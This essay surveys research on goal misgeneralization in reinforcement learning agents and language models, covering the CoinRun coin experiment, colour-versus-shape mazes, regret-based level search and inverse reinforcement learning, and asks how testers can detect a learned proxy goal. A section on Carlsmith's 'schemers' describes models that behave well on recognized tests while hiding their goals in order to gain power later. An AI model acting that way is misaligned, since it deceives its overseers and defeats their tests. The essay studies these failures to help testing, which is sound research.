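# Must testers guess the proxy before they can detect goal misgeneralization?

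## How a learned proxy goal stays hidden, and how moving the coin exposed one

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning model keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. During training, the wrong goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the right one, so the model scores well and the difference appears only when circumstances change. In the best-known demonstration, a video game agent learned to run to the end of each level, although its training rewarded it only for collecting a coin. Researchers exposed the error by moving the coin away from the end of the level, which they did because they had that particular error in mind. How far testers can do without such a guess depends on what stays hidden in cases like this, and why.

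Most of the clean examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given an observation. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The training distribution is the set of situations that come up in training, together with how often each one occurs. A situation unlike those in training is out-of-distribution.

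Designers choose a reward to measure how well an agent pursues their intended goal. But the reward can only distinguish policies by their behaviour in training situations. If some other goal, a proxy goal, calls for nearly the same behaviour in all of those situations, a policy that pursues the proxy earns nearly as much reward as one that pursues the intended goal. Which policy the agent learns then depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal does, or when it gives them more frequent feedback.

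Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say a model has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally, let alone desire it. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they also require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to perform the task.

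### Lost ability and wrong rewards

That last requirement separates goal misgeneralization from plain loss of ability, where an agent in an unfamiliar situation stops doing anything sensible. In slides on their work, Langosco and colleagues produce loss of ability in the coin game by changing the contrast of the image. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and had trained alongside a partner bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and accumulated negative reward. It would have done better by standing still or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. Greater competence can also make the problem worse. *The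 Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans ahead with a learned model of its environment and a biased learned estimate of reward, a better model makes it plan more effectively towards the wrong thing.

Goal misgeneralization has similar symptoms to specification gaming, in which designers write a reward that fails to capture what they want and the model exploits the gap. Testers can tell the two apart by the reward. It stays high when a model behaves badly through specification gaming, but as Langosco and colleagues point out, a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the training reward itself once the situation changes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, meaning that several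 goals fit it equally well on the training data.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the faults can also occur together, and outside toy examples it can be hard to tell which has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned a proxy goal, "be informative", which called for the same answers as the intended goal on the innocuous training questions. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have favoured the bad answer. Much of the coin game's value is that it doesn't have this ambiguity.

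### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional platform game from Procgen, a suite of games whose levels are generated by a program so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts at the left, observes the pixels on the screen, and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, normally on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

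The reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behavior.

The researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

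Counting missed coins does not quite establish this, because an agent running through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. An agent that collects a third of the coins, for example, may be weakly pursuing them or just bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy would collect the coin if it couldn't see it. This "invisible coin" baseline is the result expected from a policy that has misgeneralized completely. Their agents, even those that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level, showed a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than the baseline. Perhaps the agents were slightly drawn to the coin, but deaths along the way would also have lowered the rate, since the researchers counted only runs that missed the coin and reached the end. They measured deaths and stuck agents separately, on levels like those used in training, to avoid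 mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels (2,000 of the usual 100,000) greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares improved it further. The network could therefore pick out the coin and learn its value once some training levels placed the coin away from the end, which rules out inability as the explanation for the earlier failure.

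*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that if the situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal remains approximately optimal by the usual standard, average reward. If the coin were misplaced in one level in a thousand, an agent that always ran right would miss at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training would have little to correct. In CoinRun, misplacing the coin in 2% of levels was evidently enough to affect what the agent learned.

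Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. When they let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing the intended goal, which is detection. Identification means finding out what goal it was pursuing instead, and that requires more evidence. A candidate proxy is a specific hypothesis about which proxy goal the agent had learned. "Move right" and "go to the wall" are both candidates, and under either one the agent would run past a coin in the middle of the level. A level with the coin there is therefore a distinguishing test for either candidate, meaning an environment or input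 on which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. It doesn't show which candidate is right, because both predict the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment, with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to decide in favour of "move right".

The same difficulty turns up in the formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what an agent observed and did. They compute how probable $\tau$ would be if the policy were an "agent" pursuing some reward function $R$, and how probable it would be if the policy were a "device" $d$, a fixed rule with no goal behind it:

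$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. The researchers tested this on artificial trajectories in a small grid. They assigned trajectories that headed for the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Trajectories that wandered at random got 0.07, unless they happened on a memorized path.

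*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward. For a tester, the sum over $R$ is a greater obstacle, because it needs a list of goals that the policy might have. In the grid, the list is easy to write: one goal for each accessible square, plus the true goal wherever it is. The researchers acknowledge that in a large environment it is hard to define useful weights over possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. For the video games, they proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour, as a tester would.

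### Models that play along with training

The CoinRun agent did not conceal anything. Its network had no memory of earlier frames, so it chose each action from the current frame alone and processed frames from test levels like any others. More capable models might conceal their goals, which would matter a good deal for what a test can prove.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether advanced systems might fake good behaviour during training. Carlsmith calls a model a "training-gamer" if it understands its training process and deliberately aims to do well in it. Some training-gamers would value high reward for its own sake. Others, the "schemers", would seek it as a way to gain power later. A schemer has a reason to behave well on any test it recognizes, whatever its goal, so testers can learn little about that goal from a good result.

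Other models do not play the training game. Carlsmith's example is a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold things, and that learns to collect gold things in general. If a tester puts it where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, it goes for the cupcakes and loses reward, without first considering how this will look. Carlsmith argues that a model whose goal does not extend beyond the current episode would do this even if it knew the reward would be negative. He thinks models that don't play the training game will generally respond fairly straightforwardly to tests, but "humans still need to figure out what tests to run" and be willing to spend the time and effort to run them.

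The line is not perfectly sharp. Carlsmith considers a model that mostly just follows its own goal in training but pretends to be aligned whenever humans ask about its intentions, and he treats that model as equivalent to a schemer. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes a model's reasoning during training from its behavior in deployment, arguing that the behavior is what ultimately matters. A model could never think about deceiving anyone during training and still act against its developers later, in circumstances that nobody had tested.

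Still, a model that pursues its proxy without reasoning about training has no reason to behave differently when tested, so if the proxy goes unnoticed, the tests didn't cover the situations that would reveal it. The CoinRun agent would have run past the coin for any tester who thought to move it.

### Why ordinary testing finds nothing

The usual way to check a trained model is to test it on new examples from the same source as the training data. In CoinRun, these are new levels from the same generator, all with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to run right passes them all, apart from the occasional death, so a million such levels would reveal no more about its goal than ten. Procgen's varied levels taught the agent to handle many arrangements of obstacles and enemies, but the coin's position never varied, so they could not distinguish the goal of running right from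 the goal of getting the coin. Carlsmith points out that if coins are the only gold things around, a model that pursues gold in general does exactly as well as one that pursues coins, however hard training pushes for maximum reward.

A tester therefore has to leave the training distribution, and there are indefinitely many ways to do that. Shah and colleagues call features "fixed" if they happened not to change during training. For a system that arranges people's social lives, the absence of a pandemic or of a major war might be a fixed feature. In CoinRun, the coin's position was fixed, and so were the agent's starting side and the wall beside the coin. Thirty features with two settings each would give more than a billion combinations.

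Most departures from the training levels would also reveal nothing about the agent's goal. Altering the contrast of the image makes the agent fail. Starting it a little further along the level leaves the coin at the end, so both goals still lead to the same behavior. A useful change has to make the two goals lead to different behavior while leaving the agent's abilities intact. Any testing procedure, whether a person or a program runs it, can produce only some range of environments or inputs, called its test space. If that space contains no distinguishing test for the proxy, the procedure will not find the proxy however long it runs.

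Carlsmith requires only that a model not act badly given the options and constraints it will actually face, not that it behave well on every conceivable input. But someone must then foresee what it will face, and Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before deployment. They point out that developers often fail at this even in image classification, where one system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. When they wrote, no one knew how many fixed features conceal a problem like this. They had designed many of their own examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. They asked for research that systematically varies such features and estimates what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization.

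## What a tester has to guess, and what randomization can replace

To vary a fixed feature of the environment, a tester has to choose which feature to vary and needs a standard for judging whether the model's behavior was wrong. A guess about the proxy also helps, because it suggests where to look. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had all three from the start: they varied the coin's position, they suspected the proxy was "move right", and they counted a run as a failure if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. But their guess about the proxy mattered less than it seems to have.

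### Random placement needs no candidate proxy

In the test levels, the coin could be in any accessible place, and nothing else in the layout still predicted where. An agent heading for the right-hand end, the end wall, the highest platform or the widest gap would usually miss the coin, whether or not the tester had thought of that goal. So a tester who suspected only that something other than the coin was guiding the agent could have run the same test and got the same result.

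Suppose every level forks and the tester puts the coin in one of the two branches at random. An agent guided by anything unrelated to that random choice will pick the coin's branch half the time, so its chance of picking correctly on ten levels in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten levels will almost always expose such an agent, and the tester doesn't have to guess what else it might be pursuing.

The tester still had to know that the coin was the intended goal, which is clear from the reward function, and to think of varying its position. Random placement would also fail to detect an agent that visited every reachable place, because that agent would collect the coin wherever it was.

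Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in another Procgen game, a maze in which the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. They trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and when they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner and found, somewhat to their surprise, that the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A tester who heard that the cheese had moved around during training might not check whether the agent relied on position, which would be a mistake if the cheese had moved only a little. The CoinRun agents needed less variation, so how much is enough seems to depend on the game.

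### Proxies that random placement cannot separate

Random placement breaks the links between the goal object and its surroundings, but not the links between the object's own properties, because those properties move with the object.

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line appeared in a random place in each maze, so the agent could not learn to rely on its position. But the object was always both yellow and a line. At test time, the researchers gave the agent a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). A tester who only moved the yellow line around might never have seen the agent fail. To find its preference, the researchers had to think of colour and shape as separate properties and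 put objects in the maze that the training levels never contained.

Even "it prefers colour to shape" turned out to be only roughly right. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the goal object through one specific colour channel of the screen image (red, green or blue), and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. An agent that relied on the green channel would choose a yellow gem over a red line, because yellow is a mixture of red and green, but it might choose a green object just as readily. The original test could not have distinguished that agent from one that preferred yellow.

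Keys and Chests, adapted from another Procgen game, needed a different kind of change, in the ratio of keys to chests. The agent picks up keys, uses one up on each chest it opens, and gets reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. The researchers then reversed the ratio. Only half the keys were now useful, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, instead of opening chests. Shuffling the keys and chests around the maze would not have shown that the agent valued keys too much, because every key is worth having, wherever it is, as long as chests outnumber keys.

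Language models can pick up proxies of this kind from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues showed the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before answering. Gopher generalized correctly when an expression had one or three unknowns, but when it had none, the model asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. To find this failure, a tester had to choose to vary the number of unknowns, and would still have missed it by trying only one and three.

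In all of these cases, once someone had picked out the feature, a program could have varied it by drawing colours, shapes, key counts or numbers of unknowns at random, without a candidate proxy. So randomization can largely replace guessing the proxy when the aim is only to detect a wrong goal, but it can't replace choosing what to randomize.

### Deciding what counts as failure

In CoinRun, a tester can recognize failure because an agent that misses the coin gets no reward. The yellow gem test has no such standard, because the object rewarded in training was both yellow and a line, and the reward doesn't determine which property mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". To apply that label, someone has to know which property the designers wanted the agent to pursue, and the designers may never have thought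 about it.

Keys and Chests has a clear reward, but total reward is a poor guide to whether an agent's goal has misgeneralized. An agent that collects every surplus key and then opens every chest still earns the full reward, but later. The delay lowers its discounted return, which gives less weight to later rewards. A program that flagged episodes with low total reward would miss these detours, though a person watching the game would notice them at once. A tester also can't just compare the score with the score in training, since one maze may offer more reward than another.

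In such cases the tester lacks a reference value, a level of reward below which performance counts as bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that Shah and colleagues do not formally specify one either, but one of their experiments shows how to get a comparison in practice. In a small grid world, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed any monster that ran into it. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and then let it run for 200 steps. In the longer run it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The researchers could tell that this was excessive because another agent, trained on 200-step episodes, collected more apples and fewer shields.

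That comparison is convincing, but it needed a second agent trained on the condition missing from the first agent's training. A tester who didn't suspect that episode length mattered would have had no reason to train one. The alternative is to estimate the best possible reward in each test environment and measure the policy's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of that estimate.

### Finding out which goal the CoinRun agent followed

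To identify the proxy, a tester needs candidates. Langosco and colleagues say that they hypothesized the proxy in each of their experiments and that other goals might explain the same behaviour. They only needed to show that a plausible proxy existed, but in CoinRun they also tested "move right" against its rival, "go to the wall".

To investigate this, they used the two components that their training algorithm produces. The "actor" is the policy, which chooses the actions. The "critic" receives the same frame and estimates how much reward is still to come, and training adjusts the actor to reach situations to which the critic assigns high value. If the critic assigned value to coins, its estimate should rise when a coin is in view.

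The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also made attribution maps from the gradient of the estimate with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the estimate would change if a pixel changed slightly. This is a white-box method because it uses the model's internal workings, whereas black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

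The researchers did not put much weight on the maps because the sign of the effect was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. The researchers therefore looked only at the size of the effects, and concluded that the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

The evidence so far favoured the wall as the agent's goal. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. If the wall was its goal, the agent should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall,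 where the coin had usually been in training, but the agent kept walking.

The critic's estimates alone would have led a tester to name the wrong proxy for the agent's behaviour. Finding the error required a test on which "move right" and "go to the wall" predicted different actions, and the researchers could build that test only because they had both candidates in mind. The 114 cases also amount to one test repeated many times. They are strong evidence that the agent was not going to the wall, but "get as far as possible from the start" predicts the same behaviour in them as "move right", so running more cases with permeable walls would not separate those two.

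### How many tests identification takes

The number of tests needed to identify the proxy is a fairly small problem, at least in an idealized case, even when there are many possible proxies.

Suppose a policy always heads for the same one of 1,000 listed features, and a tester can put each feature on the left or the right of a level independently of the others. The tester numbers the features from 0 to 999 and writes each number as ten binary digits. In the first level, the tester puts every feature whose first digit is 0 on the left and the rest on the right. The second level uses the second digit, and so on. The policy's direction in each level gives one digit of the number of the feature it is following. Ten levels are enough to identify the feature, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ is more than 1,000.

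Now suppose the policy follows a pair of features, such as "yellow and next to a wall". There are $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs. A test with two outcomes can at best halve the candidates, so the tester needs at least 19 tests ($2^{18}$ is 262,144), and perhaps more if no level splits the pairs evenly. Even if the policy might depend on any combination of the 1,000 features, the minimum is only 1,000 tests. Real agents die and get stuck, so the tester would have to repeat each test, but that is feasible in a simulator.

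The main difficulty is that the list of features may be incomplete. Suppose the policy follows an unlisted feature that happens to be on the left in all ten levels. The answers are then 0000000000, and the tester wrongly concludes that the policy follows feature 0. If the unlisted feature appears on either side at random, about 98% of the possible results match some feature on the list. The tester can catch the mistake by renumbering the features and repeating the tests, because the second round will probably point to a different feature. That would show that the list is incomplete, but no number of further tests on the same list would identify the missing feature.

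The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose has the same limitation. Besides judging whether a policy is goal-directed, it gives a way to infer which reward function $R$ the policy is pursuing from an observed trajectory $\tau$:

$$\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R).$$

This is Bayes' rule. The weight on each goal after the observation is proportional to its weight beforehand multiplied by the probability of the trajectory given that goal. In the researchers' 20-by-20 grid, every goal on the list was a single square to reach, and all had equal weight beforehand. If a policy takes a short path to one square from many starting points, the weight soon concentrates on that square. But a goal with no weight beforehand has none afterwards, whatever the policy does, and this applies to "reach either of these two squares",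 which was not on the list. Adding goals of this kind quickly makes the calculation unmanageable. If all 400 squares were accessible and a goal could be any set of squares, there would be more than $10^{120}$ goals to weigh.

### Choosing environments to reveal a goal

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) make more progress without a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Behaviour in a single environment usually fits more than one reward function, and Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons for this.

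An agent's behaviour can fail to identify its reward function for two reasons. The first is "representational unidentifiability". Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change what the agent will do in any environment. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may also do anything, so no experiment can rule out indifference. A tester can mostly ignore this kind of unidentifiability, since confusing two goals that lead to the same behaviour everywhere does no harm. The second reason is "experimental unidentifiability", where two reward functions both explain what the agent has done so far but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability.

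In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x, and passes through a square y when y is on the way. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it does value y. Another arrangement shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

They then consider an experimenter who can change the environment in any way at all, including which action leads from which state to which other state. The procedure has two stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent a choice within each pair: stay here or switch. One experiment can cover all the pairs, and half of the states drop out each time, so with $d$ states it takes about $\log_2 d$ experiments to find the best one. The same method finds the worst. In the second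 stage, the experimenter offers the agent a choice in every other state $s$. It can stay in $s$, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best state otherwise. At the value of $\alpha_s$ where the agent is indifferent,

$$R(s)=\alpha_s R_{\min}+(1-\alpha_s)R_{\max}.$$

The experimenter approximates that value by repeatedly halving the range, for all states at once. The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With 1,000 states, about thirty experiments would determine every reward to within roughly a thousandth of the range between best and worst.

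This covers every possible reward function over those states, so nobody has to think of "move right" or any other goal in advance. But the experimenter still has to supply the states. If the description of a state leaves out the colour of an object or the number of keys left, no reward function over those states can depend on it. The method also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that the experimenter can see what it would do in every state. A CoinRun agent that sometimes runs into a buzzsaw violates the optimality assumption.

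Amin and Singh think such complete control of an environment is unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best guess from any single maze had an error of more than 5. They then compared random mazes with mazes chosen by an algorithm that tried to rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the chosen mazes and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because they had already given all the information that typical mazes contain.

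The algorithm chose from small batches of mazes made by the same random generator that one of its rivals used, so its advantage came from selection rather than from access to stranger mazes. Random variation is good at exposing a goal that fails often, but it can be slow to distinguish goals that differ only in unusual arrangements. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to predict what an agent should do in new ones.

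### Whether any finite set of tests can be enough

One objection to this whole approach is that, for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but behaves differently in every other situation. If a tester adds more tests, another policy passes those too. So it might seem that no amount of testing can establish that a model has the intended goal.

This is logically correct, but testers rarely need that much. If a policy passes 300 levels drawn at random from a generator, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the levels the generator produces, because a policy that failed on 1% would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. This holds for any policy and any proxy, but only for levels the generator can produce, so the tester still has to choose what to vary.

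Shah and colleagues discuss a version of the objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem (roughly, that no learning method does well on every possible problem). They reply that the worst failures would come from models that know they are doing something unwanted, and that researchers can look for signs of that knowledge. That may be right about deceptive models, but it doesn't help with a CoinRun agent, which has no such knowledge.

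A better reply for these agents is that training favours some of the policies that fit over others. A policy that behaves perfectly on exactly the tester's 300 levels and wrongly elsewhere exists in principle, but nothing in training would steer the algorithm towards it, because the algorithm never sees those levels. Proxies that are simple or give frequent feedback are more likely. If learning strongly favours a few proxies, a modest set of tests aimed at those could be very useful.

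The evidence on how strongly it favours them is mixed. In CoinRun, agents trained from different random starting points all ran to the right, which suggests a strong preference. The maze with the yellow gem suggests a weaker one, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) could change which feature an agent preferred. They also found that some seeds produced outliers.

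In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same sort of variation outside games. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To check for this, they trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds and ran "stress tests" on each copy, evaluations designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Fifty image classifiers all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They found similar effects in models that read retinal scans, predict kidney injury and process language.

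In one language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test set, but their scores on stress tests varied far more. A model's result on one stress test typically did little to predict its result on another, unless the two tests had the same target. A tester who finds that a model doesn't rely on word overlap, for instance, has learned little about how it handles antonyms. The results also apply only to the model tested, since a model trained with another seed may behave differently.

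They also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically, and the result gives the objection some support. For each trained network, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects another network trained in the same way with different random weights. The harmful shift depends on the network's own random weights, so nobody could guess it from knowledge of the task alone.

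But variation between seeds can also help a tester who has no candidate proxy. If several models trained in the same way disagree about an input, the training data did not determine how to treat it, so the input is worth examining. The image classifiers in this study disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test images from 113 categories, and on 51% of images that showed the same categories of object in more varied settings. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models and deferring to a human when they disagree during deployment.

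But comparing seeds can't expose a proxy that every copy has learned. The CoinRun agents, for example, would all have run past the coin. The method therefore covers different cases from the reply to the objection. Where learning strongly favours one proxy, a tester has some hope of predicting it but won't see the copies disagree. If no proxy is strongly favoured, the copies will disagree, but the next model may have a different proxy.

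It would help testers to know which proxies a given kind of training favours. Shah and colleagues say that their account of goal misgeneralization does not predict this, and that doing so would take a better understanding of inductive biases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of predicting, from how an agent was trained, what it will do in environments it has not seen. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and evaluates each on more than 250 out-of-distribution environments. Such results could replace some of a tester's hunches with measured frequencies, but only for goals that lead to different behaviour in those environments. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that tests for practical applications still require domain knowledge to give good coverage of the ways a model might fail.

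## Searching environments for the ones where a policy fails

Once a tester has chosen what to vary, a program can search for environments where the policy fails. It generates an environment, runs the policy in it and measures how far the policy falls short of the best possible result. It keeps the environments with the largest shortfalls, makes small changes to them and runs the policy again. The program doesn't need a candidate proxy, because it only measures performance on the intended goal.

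The shortfall is the policy's regret. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use regret both to analyse goal misgeneralization and to train agents that avoid it. Let $\theta$ be a single environment, or level, such as one maze with its walls, starting square and cheese. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect there under the reward function $R$, with later rewards counting for less. The regret is

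$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and each step after the first multiplies that reward by 0.99. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best possible return is $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. A mouse that has learned to go to the top left corner finds nothing there and stays until the episode ends, so its return is 0 and its regret is about 0.91. If the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse takes the shortest path to it and its regret is 0. A program that keeps the first maze and drops the second has found a distinguishing test without being told anything about corners.

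Regret also reflects delay, which total reward does not. If the mouse visited the corner first and reached the cheese twenty steps late, its regret would be about 0.17. The size of this effect depends on the discount factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 0.999 in their experiments, and with that factor the same detour would add only 0.02 to regret.

When the researchers had the program search for levels with a low score instead, it collected mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up around 80% of its collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of the mazes that the ordinary generator produced with the cheese in the corner. No policy can score in such a maze, so a score of zero there isn't evidence about the mouse's goal. Searching for high regret avoids the problem because the best possible return in these mazes is also zero, which makes the regret zero.

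### What a bound on regret would guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by comparing the intended goal $R$ with a proxy goal $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

An environment is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. The maze with the cheese ten steps away and the corner empty is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ up to 0.9. A particular mouse might still run over the cheese on its way to the corner, so the definition requires only that some such policy fail.

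The researchers then suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and that all the others are non-distinguishing. Because training is never perfect, they allow it to end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the training objective.

Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return on a fixed mixture of levels. It assumes returns between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies

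$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C,$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ are the two mixtures. For example, if one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, all deployment levels are, and $C$ is 0.9, a policy can come within 0.01 of the best average in training and still lose more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

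The second theorem is about training that minimizes regret on the worst mixture of levels an adversary can choose, an objective called minimax expected regret. If

$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon,$$

then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

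The proxy $\tilde R$ does not appear in the condition. If a tester could show that a policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level of the test space, no proxy could be causing more than $\varepsilon$ of regret in any of them, even a proxy nobody has thought of. A real search finds only the worst level it comes across. If the true worst-case regret exceeds the regret in that level by at most $\eta$, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\eta$, but usually nobody knows $\eta$.

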